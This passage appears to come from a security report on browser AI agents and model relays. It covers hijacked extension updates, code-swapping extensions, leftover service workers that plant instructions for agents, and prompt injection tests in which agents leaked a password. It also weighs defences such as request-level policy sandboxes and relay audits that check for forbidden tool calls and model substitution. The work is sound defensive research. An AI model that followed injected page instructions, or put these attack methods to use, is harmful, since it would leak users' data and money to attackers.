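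The incident was part of a larger campaign. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites an outside investigation that found over 30 other extensions the campaign may have compromised, with more than 2.6 million users combined. That total includes everyone who had the extensions, so the number who lost data could be much lower.

Ting also said the attacker seemed to be after logins to AI platforms. Later evidence for this is thin. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) describes a configuration that contained ChatGPT addresses and was found on a tiny share of affected machines, but it stopped the code from sending any data. The company suspects that this configuration came from another extension in the campaign.

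### Why an update inherits permissions

Chrome checks for extension updates at startup and every few hours, according to Chrome for Developers' *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. It installs an update once the extension is idle, meaning the extension's service worker has stopped and none of its pages, such as a side panel, are open. An employee who keeps his agent's side panel open all day therefore gets its updates, including security fixes, late.

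Chrome asks the user to approve an extension update only if the new version needs more authority. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, Chrome records every permission the user has granted the extension and not revoked, then compares the warnings for those permissions with the warnings for the new version. If the new version would produce an additional warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Otherwise the new code runs with the old permissions.

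Suppose an employee has let his spelling checker extension read and change every page. If an update makes it copy his hotel receipt, he sees no warning because the update needs no new permission. Chrome checks whether an update needs more permissions than he has granted, but not who wrote the new code or what it does.

An attacker who publishes a hostile update can also regain a permission that an honest developer had removed, because Chrome still counts it as granted. Suppose version 1 of an extension had access to the user's cookies, version 2 dropped that permission, and the attacker's version 3 requests it again. Anyone who installed version 1 gets no warning.

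Controls on updates have to work before an update reaches the user, at the publisher or at the company that manages the browser. Asking the user to approve every update would hardly help, because most users have no way to judge the new code.

Cyberhaven now requires its security team to approve applications that ask for access to employees' accounts, has removed developers' standing access to the extension store, and alerts staff whenever a new version appears. It also planned to host the extension itself, use separate software on the user's machine to check its integrity, and let customers control the rollout. A company that publishes a browser agent should do at least as much, since its extension can already act on the user's accounts.

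### Malicious extensions that imitate AI tools

Some attackers publish their own extensions and attract users by advertising AI features. In *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) screened 5,551 extensions released between January 1 and September 15, 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They combined publisher reputation, code analysis and network behaviour with human review, and found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported. Another 187 from earlier disclosures brought the total to 341, and they classed 29 of these as imitating or offering generative AI.

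The paper says in one place that all 29 were among its own discoveries, but its list has 30 entries and attributes 18 of them to earlier disclosures. Ten of those 18 come from an investigation of the Cyberhaven compromise, so some were probably legitimate extensions that an attacker had taken over. The number of extensions also does not show how many attackers there were, since one campaign used at least 68 extensions.

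The clearest case is the extension DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant, which had about 350 installations. It worked as advertised, passing questions to the real DeepSeek service and displaying the answers. Its first two versions were harmless, but a later one added code that contacted a malicious server. That update also scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, which made the change hard to find by comparing versions. A related extension imitating the Manus agent stayed in the store for about three months.

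Another extension imitated the search service Perplexity. When the user typed a question in the address bar, the browser sent it to the attacker's server. The server recorded the question and forwarded the user to the real Perplexity, which answered as normal. People tell an AI assistant far more than they type into a search engine, so this old technique now collects more sensitive information.

The paper's main example of email theft is less convincing. Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users, sent the full text of messages to its own server, including a login code in an email the user had only opened. But it advertised replies and summaries, and summarizing email on a server requires sending it there. Users might well object to sending every message automatically, but the network record proves only that the messages left the browser, not that anyone misused them.

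### EviLLM and the copied code

An extension can do serious harm with much less access than a spelling checker has. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a test extension that needs clipboard permission, a content script on the ChatGPT page, and a connection to the attacker's server. When the user presses the "copy code" button, the extension replaces the copied code with a program that does the same job but contains a security flaw. The answer that ChatGPT displays doesn't change.

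A user who reads the code carefully in the browser is therefore reading the wrong code. Signing the provider's response wouldn't help either, because the substitution happens after the response reaches the page intact.

Ryu and colleagues asked 13 people to complete two programming tasks with ChatGPT while the extension was active. Ten submitted code with both planted flaws. One participant noticed that the pasted text was wrong, assumed it was left over from the previous participant, and submitted clean code. In a second experiment, where the attacker changed the settings of the user's ChatGPT account, seven of eight participants submitted code with both flaws.

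The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for ten out of 13 runs from about 46% to 95%. The paper reports no comparison group using an unaltered ChatGPT, so it is unclear how often these participants would have submitted insecure code anyway. Most were graduate students with security training, so less experienced users would probably do no better, though according to the paper the difference could go either way. Across both experiments, people who had considered that ChatGPT's code might be malicious missed fewer flaws (correlation −0.44, *p* = 0.04), but this was one of several correlations tested and is too weak to rely on.

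The extension also returned the clean code whenever an answer contained more than one block in the same programming language. Its benign model was GPT-4o, but a newer model would make little difference because the attack does not depend on what the model writes.

This attack doesn't carry over to assistants built into code editors, although Ryu and colleagues argue that the threat applies even more there. People may be just as trusting of those assistants, but a coding agent that writes files directly never uses the browser's clipboard. For people who copy code from a chat page, the useful precaution is to review it after pasting, or to scan it then, though scanners miss flaws and raise false alarms.

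### How a page service worker operates

A website can leave a page service worker in a browser, and like an extension, it can stay there after the user has forgotten about it. The rules are in *Service Workers Nightly* (2026), the October draft of the web standard from W3C, the consortium that develops many of the web's standards.

W3C restricts service workers because they can make a brief compromise last, letting an attacker "turn a bad day into a bad eternity". The page that registers a worker and the worker's script must both come from the same origin, so a company that only supplies scripts to the site from its own servers cannot install one. The site must also use HTTPS, except when developers are testing on their own machines.

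Each service worker has a scope, the part of the site it controls. By default, a script stored under `/claims/` controls only pages under `/claims/`, but the server can widen this with a response header. W3C warns that paths aren't a hard security boundary, so two customers who share one origin shouldn't depend on paths to isolate them from each other.

A worker goes through these stages:

1. A page asks the browser to register a script for a certain scope.
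2. The browser downloads the script and installs the worker.
3. If an older worker still controls open pages, the new one normally waits for those pages to close. It can also ask to take over at once.
4. The active worker answers the requests that pages in its scope make, including the request for the page itself, or passes them to the network.
5. The browser stops the worker when it has nothing to do and starts it again for the next request.

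The registration also survives a restart of the browser. Chromium describes it as persisting indefinitely, until the browser evicts it or someone deletes it.

To update a service worker, the browser downloads the worker's script again and compares it byte for byte with the installed copy. This download bypasses the worker, so a hostile worker can't block its own replacement. If the script has changed, the browser installs the new version. If the download fails, the old worker stays in place.

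### A repaired site with a worker left behind

Suppose an attacker takes over the employee's expense-site server on Monday and adds a service worker script. That afternoon the employee's agent opens the site, and the page registers the worker. On Tuesday the site's owner discovers the break-in, restores the server and deletes the attacker's files.

On Thursday the employee asks his agent to file another claim. The browser starts the old worker, which answers the request with its own version of the form instead of the repaired server's. This form shows the wrong bank account for the payment and includes an instruction for the agent to attach last month's bank statements. The agent reads the page and fills in the form.

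The address is correct and the connection is properly encrypted, so an agent that trusts pages by exact hostname will trust this one. A colleague who first visited on Wednesday sees the genuine form, which makes the problem hard to reproduce.

Deleting the attacker's script from the server helps keep the malicious service worker installed. When the browser checks for an update, the server replies that the file doesn't exist, and under the W3C's rules a failed download leaves the installed worker in place. The site's owner should instead publish a harmless script at the same address that takes over immediately, deletes the stored pages, and unregisters itself. The script has to delete those pages because changing a worker's script doesn't remove them.

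The owner may not know the address of the attacker's worker script, especially after wiping the server. But browsers add a header to requests for worker scripts, so if the server logs that header, the owner can find the address in the logs when a leftover worker checks for an update.

This example is hypothetical, based on the standard's rules rather than a recorded attack. None of the flaws in Claude in Chrome or Gemini's panel involved a page service worker.

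### The limits of a leftover worker

Most importantly, the worker is confined to the expense site's origin, so it can't read the employee's webmail. The attacker must also have been able to serve a script from the expense site, and being able to insert text into one of its pages usually isn't enough for that. If the user holds Shift while reloading, the page loads without the worker.

The service worker also can't change what the server accepts. If the expense site pays only the bank account in the employee's personnel record, a different account on the form has no effect. The service worker can still hide a rejection by showing the agent a false confirmation.

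An agent weakens the origin limit because it works on several sites. The worker can't open the webmail, but it planted an instruction for the agent to fetch bank statements from there. The attack is now prompt injection, so it succeeds only if the model follows the instruction and no control outside the model, such as a rule on which requests the agent may send, stops the transfer.

### Controls on extensions and stored workers

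| Control | Hostile update to an approved extension | Worker left by a repaired site | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension allowlist | Little help, unless it also fixes the version | No effect | Someone has to review each extension |
| Delayed updates | Stops it if someone detects it during the delay | No effect | Security fixes arrive late |
| Host restrictions | Confine it to the sites the user allows | No effect | Some extensions stop working properly |
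| Separate profile for the agent | Keeps other extensions away from the agent | Leaves old workers in the other profile | Separate logins |
| Clearing site data | No effect | Removes the worker and its stored pages | The user has to log in again |

After the Cyberhaven incident, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) advised companies to allow only approved extensions. Such an allowlist protects well against extensions that imitate DeepSeek or Perplexity, because employees can't install them. It would have done little against the malicious update to Cyberhaven's own extension, which customers had chosen as a security product. Allowlists usually approve an extension by name, so they don't stop an attacker who publishes different code under an approved name.

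Delaying updates addresses that weakness. According to Chrome for Developers, administrators can pin an extension to one version or make Chrome fetch it from a server the company controls. With the second method, a company could hold back each release for two days. This delay would have avoided version 24.10.4, whose code was active for about 25 hours, but not the Manus imitation that stayed in the store for three months. As with the cooldown for Python packages, administrators also need a way to let urgent security fixes through.

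Host restrictions hold up best against a hostile update. Chrome lets users withhold sites that an extension requests. Chromium gives the resulting permissions as an intersection:

$$P = A \cap (R \cup O) \cap U$$

Here *A* is the set of active permissions, *R* and *O* are the permissions the extension lists as required and optional, and *U* is the set the user has granted under this feature. A hostile update can add permissions to *R* but not to *U*, which only the user can enlarge. If the employee limits his spelling checker to the company wiki, an update that adds his webmail to *R* doesn't give the extension access to it.

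The restriction doesn't help when the extension plausibly needs access to the site. Someone who installs a ChatGPT helper will allow it on ChatGPT, and an extension like EviLLM needs no other site. A data-protection product presumably has to watch most of the sites its users visit, so its customers couldn't have restricted it much.

Running the agent in its own browser profile, with no other extensions, removes the need to decide which other extensions to trust. It also keeps out service workers registered in the employee's everyday profile. But the agent's profile collects new service workers as it visits sites, so it needs clearing from time to time. A fresh profile for every task would be safer, but the employee would have to log in to his webmail and the expense site each time, and many people would give up on it.

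Clearing data for the expense site removes the leftover worker and its stored pages. If the employee clears the data before the owner has repaired the server, his next visit installs the worker again. He should also close the site's tabs, because under W3C's rules an open page can remain under the worker's control until it unloads.

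## Limiting a browser agent inside the browser

Removing hostile extensions and leftover service workers protects an agent from other software in the browser, but it doesn't limit the agent itself. The employee's agent can still open any site he is logged in to and do almost anything he could do there.

### Why separate origins don't contain an agent

The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts but not agents. It stops a script in an advertisement on a travel site from reading the employee's webmail, but the advertisement can display a sentence telling his agent to copy his latest email into a form. If the model follows that instruction, the policy doesn't stop the transfer, because the browser treats the agent's navigation, clicks and typing as the user's own.

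Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, explain why the other standard protections fail in the same way.

| Protection | What it stops | Why an agent gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-origin policy | One site's scripts reading another site | The agent can open both sites and carry data between them |
| Content security policy | Scripts from sources the site hasn't approved | The attack is plain text, so it needs no script |
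| Script filters | Code hidden in comments and posts | An ordinary sentence contains no code to remove |
| Session protections | Theft of the cookies that keep a user logged in | The agent uses the logins without stealing them |
| File sandbox | Web pages opening local files | Some agents have their own access to files |

The researchers tested four agents by posting malicious comments on a website they had built, then asking the agents to do harmless tasks such as summarizing a page. The comments presented the attacker's instruction as help with the task, for example by saying that a fuller version of the page was available elsewhere. Do Browser, an agent that runs as an extension, joined a video meeting with the camera on and sent a saved Facebook password to the researchers' server. In repeated tests of another agent, Browser Use, the attacks succeeded 80–100% of the time. Those tests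 used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models resist such text much better, but the gaps in the table remain whichever model the agent uses.

Early in 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents. They looked at frames, which let one site's page display another's while the browser keeps the two apart. In four products (ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet), the agent read both pages. The researchers demonstrated data theft only on Atlas, and OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. Even so, they seem right to conclude that, for such agents, the separation between origins is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

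### Checking requests instead of clicks

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sandbox that doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. The prototype, a Chrome extension called ceLLMate, checks every HTTP request (the message a browser sends to a website's server) before it leaves the agent's session.

The researchers chose to limit requests because clicks have no fixed meaning: the same spot on the screen can hold a "read" button on one page and a "delete" button on another. Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to the Hacker News site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Both routes end in a request to the same server.

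On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, adding a login key sends a POST request (one that submits data) to a particular address. A rule about that request works regardless of how the page looks or which button the agent presses. LayerX renamed Google Drive's "Share" button in its attack on Claude in Chrome, but the new name wouldn't change the request that shares the file.

ceLLMate needs to know what each request does. The website's developers publish this in an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to named actions such as "PlaceOrder". Each entry gives the request's method, address pattern and, if necessary, contents. It can also say where to find a value that a policy needs, such as the order total.

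Developers, company administrators or trusted third parties then write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it under a condition. When the user gives the agent a task, ceLLMate selects a policy in four steps:

1. A language model lists the sites the task requires. If the task doesn't make clear which sites it needs, ceLLMate grants no access.
2. For each site, the model picks the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in any limits.
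3. The user reviews the policies and can change them.
4. ceLLMate enforces the approved policies for the session, and only the user can alter them.

The selecting model sees the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so a hostile page can't influence its choice.

Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and they compare the task to writing documentation for programmers. Persuading websites to publish sitemaps may be harder. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, notes that sites have been slow to adopt even established protections such as content security policy. A company could start with its own internal sites, where it controls both the server and the employees' browsers.

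### A policy for the expense claim

Suppose the employee asks his agent to find a hotel receipt in his webmail and claim it on the company's expense site, up to $200. The site's sitemap might contain these entries:

| Request | Action | Decision for this task |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /claims/*` | ViewClaims | Allow |
| `POST /claims/*/receipt` | AttachReceipt | Allow |
| `POST /claims/*/submit` | SubmitClaim | Allow once, up to $200 |
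| `POST /profile/bank-account` | ChangeBankDetails | Block |

In a simplified version of ceLLMate's format, the policy would be:

```json
{
  "domain": "expenses.example",
  "selected_policies": {
    "view_claims": {},
    "attach_receipt": {},
    "submit_claim_leq": {"maxAmount": 200, "maxCount": 1}
  }
}
```

The policy doesn't mention bank details because ceLLMate blocks a listed action unless a selected policy allows it. If *r* is a request to submit a claim and *n* is the number of claims the agent has already submitted, the request passes only if

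$$\mathrm{amount}(r) \le 200 \quad \text{and} \quad n = 0$$

Without the second condition, the agent could submit any number of $200 claims.

The $200 limit has to come from the employee. The receipt shows the exact price, $180, but it arrived by email, and if the selecting model read emails, their senders could influence the policy. A misled agent could therefore still claim $200 for a $180 room.

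Blocking the bank-details page may not protect the payment if the claim form also has a field for the receiving account. A hostile page could then cause the agent to submit a permitted claim with the attacker's account number. To prevent this, the sitemap would have to list the account as a value of SubmitClaim, and the policy would have to require that it match the account on file. It would be safer for the expense site not to accept an account number with a claim.

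The webmail needs its own policy that lets the agent search and read messages but not send them or set up forwarding. Then even a completely misled agent couldn't email the receipt to a stranger. It could still attach the wrong document to the claim, because ceLLMate checks whether a request is allowed but doesn't track where its data came from.

### What the evaluation measured

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks. The models chose exactly the right policies for 94.4% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed values, such as a spending limit, Claude Opus 4.5 got both the policies and the values right in 97%, GPT-5.1 in 84% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81%. These results don't support the paper's introduction where it applies the "above 94%" figure to filling in the policies' values as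 well.

Choosing an unnecessary policy is worse than leaving out a necessary one, because it gives the agent extra authority that the user may overlook in the review.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's enforcement on two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. They wrote 12 scripts that tried to carry out an attacker's goals directly, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every goal required an action that the policy forbade, so the test shows that enforcement works but doesn't measure what share of real attacks it would stop, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't measure how often a policy would stop a real agent from finishing legitimate work.

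Eleven page loads on GitLab took 13.9 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.9 seconds with ceLLMate and a 100-entry sitemap, and 16.0 seconds with a 300-entry sitemap. An agent spends far longer than that waiting for its model to respond.

### Assumptions about extensions, websites and providers

ceLLMate assumes a trustworthy browser with no hostile extension that intercepts or blocks requests. If there is one, Meng and colleagues remark, "the user has bigger problems than prompt injection attackers." That is true, but such extensions are among the main threats to browser agents, as the Cyberhaven update showed. A hostile extension might change a request after ceLLMate has checked it. If the sitemap reads the claim's amount from the page, the extension could display $180 while the form submits $1,800. It could also leave the agent alone and change the bank details from an ordinary tab, where ceLLMate's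 policy doesn't apply.

The design also assumes that attackers control only parts of a trusted site, such as comments or reviews. Someone who took over the expense site could rewrite its sitemap. They could change records on that site without the agent, but could use the agent to reach the employee's other accounts. ceLLMate would still keep the agent away from sites outside the task, and the webmail policy would still block it from sending email.

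An honest site can have an incomplete sitemap. Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate then "falls back to the status quo", so if the developers forget to list an old address for changing bank details, the agent may be able to use it. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, connections that many sites keep open for live updates.

ceLLMate holds up better against a hostile model provider, although its designers had prompt injection in mind. The 12 scripts are a fair imitation of a provider that sends harmful tool calls, and the checks don't consult the agent's model. The weak point is policy selection. If the same provider also runs the selecting model, it can choose broader policies or raise the $200 limit, and only the user's review would stop it. The company can avoid this by fixing the policy for expense claims in advance.

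### Moving enforcement into the browser

Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate as an extension because anyone can install one, but the browser's own code could enforce the same policies. The browser could check each request after every extension has finished with it, and extensions couldn't interfere with the check. It could also show the policy review in a window that pages and extensions can't control. But either the browser's maker would have to add the feature, or someone would have to maintain a modified browser.

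An extension could still use the employee's logins in his other tabs. It could also change the pages the agent reads, so the browser should take values such as the claim's amount from the request whenever possible. Some sites make this difficult. Amazon's order total, for example, appears on the checkout page but not in the request that places the order.

### Chrome's limits on origins

Google makes both Chrome and the agent in it, so it can build limits into the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that sorts the origins relevant to a task into two sets. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't show the model content from other origins, including unrelated frames within a page. A gating function that doesn't see web content decides which origins belong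 in each set.

For the expense claim, the agent probably needs write access to webmail even though it is only looking for a receipt, because it has to type a search and click on messages. That access would also let it write emails. On the expense site, the origin sets don't distinguish submitting a claim from changing bank details.

Chrome has other protections for such actions. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, sees a description of each proposed action but not the page's unfiltered content. It rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. Parker says the agent will also "try to pause" before payments, messages and other consequential actions. This is less dependable than a fixed rule against changing bank details. But Chrome's design doesn't require websites to publish anything, so it can cover far more of the web than ceLLMate can.

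Parker says that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, not the read-only set, which fits Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding that Chrome's agent read frames from other origins. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but didn't say whether the read-only set was in use.

The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, has settings for hiding frames in screenshots and for checking moves to new origins. One setting only logs the result of the check. Another groups addresses by site instead of origin, which would treat a company's main address and its subdomains alike, the kind of trust that ShadowPrompt exploited. The code doesn't show which settings are on for ordinary users, so it isn't clear how far Chrome now limits what its agent reads.

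Hiding unrelated frames would still leave much outside content visible. When a third-party script writes text directly into a page, the browser treats the text as the site's own. Iqbal found that browsers misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements this way across 1,270 real pages. Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, tracks which script wrote each element and shows the model one element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't direct a click on the checkout button. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. INTACT also relies on a trustworthy browser.

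Chrome's origin sets restrict only the agent, so companies have to control other extensions separately. The sets also give little protection against a hostile provider, because Google supplies both the agent's model and the critic, and Chromium's code includes an option to ask a server whether to allow a new origin. An attacker who controlled those systems could approve any site. Fixed rules would give better protection. According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, administrators can list the addresses where the agent may or may not act. A company could allow only the webmail and the expense site, without involving a model in the decision.

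### A separate profile or machine

Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents by where they run. An agent installed as an extension in the employee's everyday browser gets all his logins. An agent that starts a clean browser on his computer has no logins at first, but may still be able to read his files. In their tests, Browser Use ran this way and sent a local system file to the researchers' server. A remote agent in its own sandbox has neither the employee's logins nor access to his files, although OpenAI's Operator could keep logins between sessions if the user provided them.

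The expense agent needs to be signed in to the employee's webmail and the expense site wherever it runs, so a hostile page can misuse those two accounts from a separate profile or a virtual machine just as it could from his usual browser. His bank account is safe as long as he doesn't sign in to it in the agent's profile or machine. A virtual machine also protects his files, but if another company hosts it, he has to trust that company with both logins.

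The table compares the approaches. For a hostile provider, it covers only what the agent can do, because with every approach the provider can copy whatever the agent reads.

| Approach | Hostile page | Hostile extension | Hostile model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| ceLLMate as an extension | Holds for actions the policy forbids | Fails; the design assumes there is none | Holds if the provider doesn't choose the policy |
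| The same policies enforced in the browser | Holds for actions the policy forbids | Protects the check, but not the pages or the user's other tabs | Holds if the provider doesn't choose the policy |
| Chrome's origin limits | Keep the agent off unrelated sites; weak within an allowed site | No effect on the extension | Only the fixed rules hold |
| Separate profile | Limits the damage to accounts signed in there | Holds if the extension isn't in that profile | Limits the damage to accounts signed in there; files may be exposed |
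| Virtual machine | Limits the damage to accounts signed in there | Holds if the extension isn't in the machine's browser | Limits the damage to accounts signed in there and files stored there |

The best arrangement for the employee would combine two of these, a separate profile and ceLLMate. A profile with no other extensions, except the agent's own if it needs one, comes close to meeting ceLLMate's main assumption. ceLLMate then limits what the agent can do with the two accounts the profile has to contain.

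Websites can also limit the agent. When Shapira and colleagues reported their findings to Browser Use, its developers recommended accounts with limited privileges. If the expense site offered the employee a second login that could submit claims but not change bank details, the server would reject the change whether a page, an extension or the model provider caused the request. He could also forward receipts to a separate mailbox so the agent never needs access to his main one.

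## Testing agents and relays for compromised components

A customer can test a relay by sending the same requests to it and to the official service and comparing the results. Wu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Some relays gave worse answers than the official models, returned tool calls that the request had ruled out, or reported thousands of input tokens that the researchers couldn't explain. The researchers confirmed no cases of injected code.

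Ten of the relays charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. The selection criteria excluded relays that had no English interface or accepted only cryptocurrency, so these relays come from a different market than the one Liu and colleagues sampled on Taobao and in public communities.

### Answers that differ from the official models

For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service. They flagged a relay if the gap between the two scores was statistically significant, or if the gap was at least 20 percentage points with slightly weaker evidence.

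In the first round, the researchers flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten for at least one model. The worst relay got 41% of the Opus answers right, compared with 100% for the official service. A higher price is only weak evidence of a better service, because the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07) and the researchers had enlarged the sample after a pilot of low-price relays.

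The second round covered 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged in both rounds, five only in the first and two only in the second. Three of the five lost flags had rested on gaps of less than nine points, which chance could easily erase. Chance is less likely to explain one of the new flags, on a relay that charged the official price. That relay had matched Astra in the first round but scored 25 points below it in the second. Some of its answers claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and Super Bowl LX hadn't happened yet, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This would fit a relay that had begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

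To see how much substitution the test could detect, the researchers mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers, the test flagged the mixture in every simulation, for both Astra and Opus. When GPT-6 Luna substituted for Astra, the test flagged only 4% of simulations if Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and 78% if it supplied half. These detection rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had used the same models' answers to choose the questions.

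### Disabled tools and unexplained tokens

The requests for Opus declared a tool that does nothing and set the tool choice to "none", which forbids the model from calling it. In the first round, four relays returned 30 calls to this tool anyway, 24 of them from one relay. A fifth relay returned two calls to a web search that the request hadn't offered. The official services never returned such calls, and no relay did in the second round.

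The test program didn't execute the calls, and this one would have been harmless. But most of the runtimes covered so far would run a well-formed call without checking whether the user had turned the tool off. Wu and colleagues recommend that the application itself reject such calls, which is easy because it can compare each call with its original request.

The second round also compared token counts for identical requests. For one Astra question, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Of those, 4,224 came from a cache, which stores text that the provider has already processed and charges less for. Five relays in total reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service.

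Customers could check their balance at six of the 20 relays, and at all six the charge matched the reported tokens to the cent. Only one of these six was among the five with large surpluses, so its customers pay for the extra tokens. Cached input made up about 29% of what it charged the researchers for Astra. The amounts were tiny in this test, but the same share of a company's monthly bill would matter.

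### Possible causes

A hidden system prompt would produce a cached block of the same size in every request, but a relay operator could report the same numbers by inflating the token count. Wu and colleagues can't tell these apart because the relay supplies both the token count and the account balance.

Hidden instructions could also explain the worse answers. In an early pilot, the official Opus model answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the request told it to refuse if it didn't know the answer, and 20 of 40 without that instruction. A relay could therefore serve the genuine model but make it look like a cheaper one by adding instructions. All five relays with large token surpluses were flagged for worse answers in both rounds, which makes added instructions a serious alternative explanation to model substitution. The relay with the largest surplus also showed signs of wrapping each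 request in text meant for a coding tool.

The forbidden tool calls may also have an innocent explanation. The relay may have added them, but the upstream model may instead have ignored the setting that forbids them, or the software that converts between message formats may have lost it. These results show that the customer didn't get what the request specified, but they don't establish that an operator meant to deceive anyone.

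*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also tries to identify the substitute model by fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers with the characteristic answers of known models. According to Wu and colleagues, that study identified 17 unofficial services and tested three in detail. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched a Qwen2.5 model. A system prompt is unlikely to explain such a large gap in quality. But fingerprinting can identify only models in the researchers' collection, and Wu and colleagues cite work that trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

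*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) presents GateScope, a program that audits relays through the public interface that customers use. It checks response content, billing and latency. It also checks whether a relay keeps track of a conversation over several turns, which the 20-relay study couldn't test because it used single requests. GateScope reports inconsistencies without inferring what happens inside the relay, which is a sensible limit for a test from outside.

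### What a clean result means

The 3,332 responses without a confirmed injection were answers to harmless requests for code and setup instructions. Automated checks for lookalike package names, unexpected web addresses, dangerous commands and encoded text flagged 91 relay responses. The researchers read all 91 in context and judged them benign.

Suppose that relays altered each response with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding no altered response among *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

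$$(1-p)^{3332} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3332} \approx 0.0009$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 0.09%, or one response in about 1,100. At that rate, a coding session with 200 responses would have a 16% chance of containing at least one altered response.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because operators decide whether to tamper, and a thousand clean responses from one relay are not evidence about another. The first round of screening found no tampering in 19 relays. If each relay either tampers or doesn't, and the test catches every one that does, the upper limit on the share of tampering relays is about 15%. In Liu and colleagues' earlier study, 2.1% of relays injected code. At that rate, about two in three groups of 19 would contain no injecting relay. The clean result is therefore consistent with the earlier study and doesn't show that this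 part of the market is safer.

A relay that tampers only under certain conditions undermines the calculation altogether. Let *t* be the share of test requests that meet the relay's condition, and *a* the share of those that it alters. The test limits only the product of the two, so

$$a \le \frac{0.0009}{t}$$

If 1% of the test requests meet the condition, the relay could alter 9% of them. If none do, the relay could alter every response that matters to the developer without the test detecting it.

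*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes two relays with triggers. One waited for 50 requests, and the other waited for auto-approved Rust or Go sessions. Wu and colleagues might have caught the first. They scheduled 135 questions and 50 code requests for each model, so the relay could have reached its limit before the screening ended, depending on the order of the requests and on what it counted. They would almost certainly have missed the second, because their screening didn't include an agent working on a project.

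The calculation also assumes that the screening detects every altered response. If it detected only half, the upper limit would double to 0.18%. The checks would probably have missed security flaws in otherwise ordinary code, like those in Luo and colleagues' altered Django patches.

Customers can make a relay test more realistic by running it from their usual accounts during real agent sessions and repeating it every few weeks. But they still can't know which condition a hostile operator has chosen to trigger an attack, so a clean result never justifies turning off a policy gate.

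### Replacing a component with a hostile stand-in

The developer has more control if she tests her own agent instead of the relay. She can replace a component with a stand-in that always attacks and see whether the agent's protections hold, without having to guess what would trigger a real attack.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes SIDEL, a framework for testing the effects of a compromised relay. It records the real model's responses, then replays them either unchanged or with one malicious tool call inserted. The coding agent runs in an isolated container, and SIDEL records how the project changes after each turn.

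A complete test of the build agent and the expense agent would need two more stand-ins, a hostile extension and a hostile website. Each test needs three runs. In the honest run, the component behaves properly, which shows whether the protections interfere with normal work. In the hostile run, the component attacks with the protections on. The third run repeats the attack with the protections off, or against an agent known to be vulnerable. If the third run also shows no damage, the attack was broken or the monitoring missed the damage, so the hostile run is not evidence that the protections work.

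| Stand-in | Safe outcome | Effect that decides the result | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider stub that returns valid but unauthorized tool calls | The runtime refuses the call before it runs | No process opens the decoy key, nothing reaches the test server, and the test payment account is unchanged | Recorded honest responses; the same call with the policy gate off |
| Extension without permissions that sends the agent a task | The agent starts nothing, or waits for an approval that the extension can't give | The test mail server records no messages read or sent | A person starts the same task; the same extension with an older, vulnerable agent |
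| Test site whose service worker remains after a repair | The agent gets the repaired page, or doesn't act on the altered one | The expense server stores no altered claim, and the mail server records no request for bank statements | A fresh browser profile; the old profile with the agent's limits off |

All the keys, accounts and messages must be fake, and the machine must be one that the tester can erase.

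#### The provider stub

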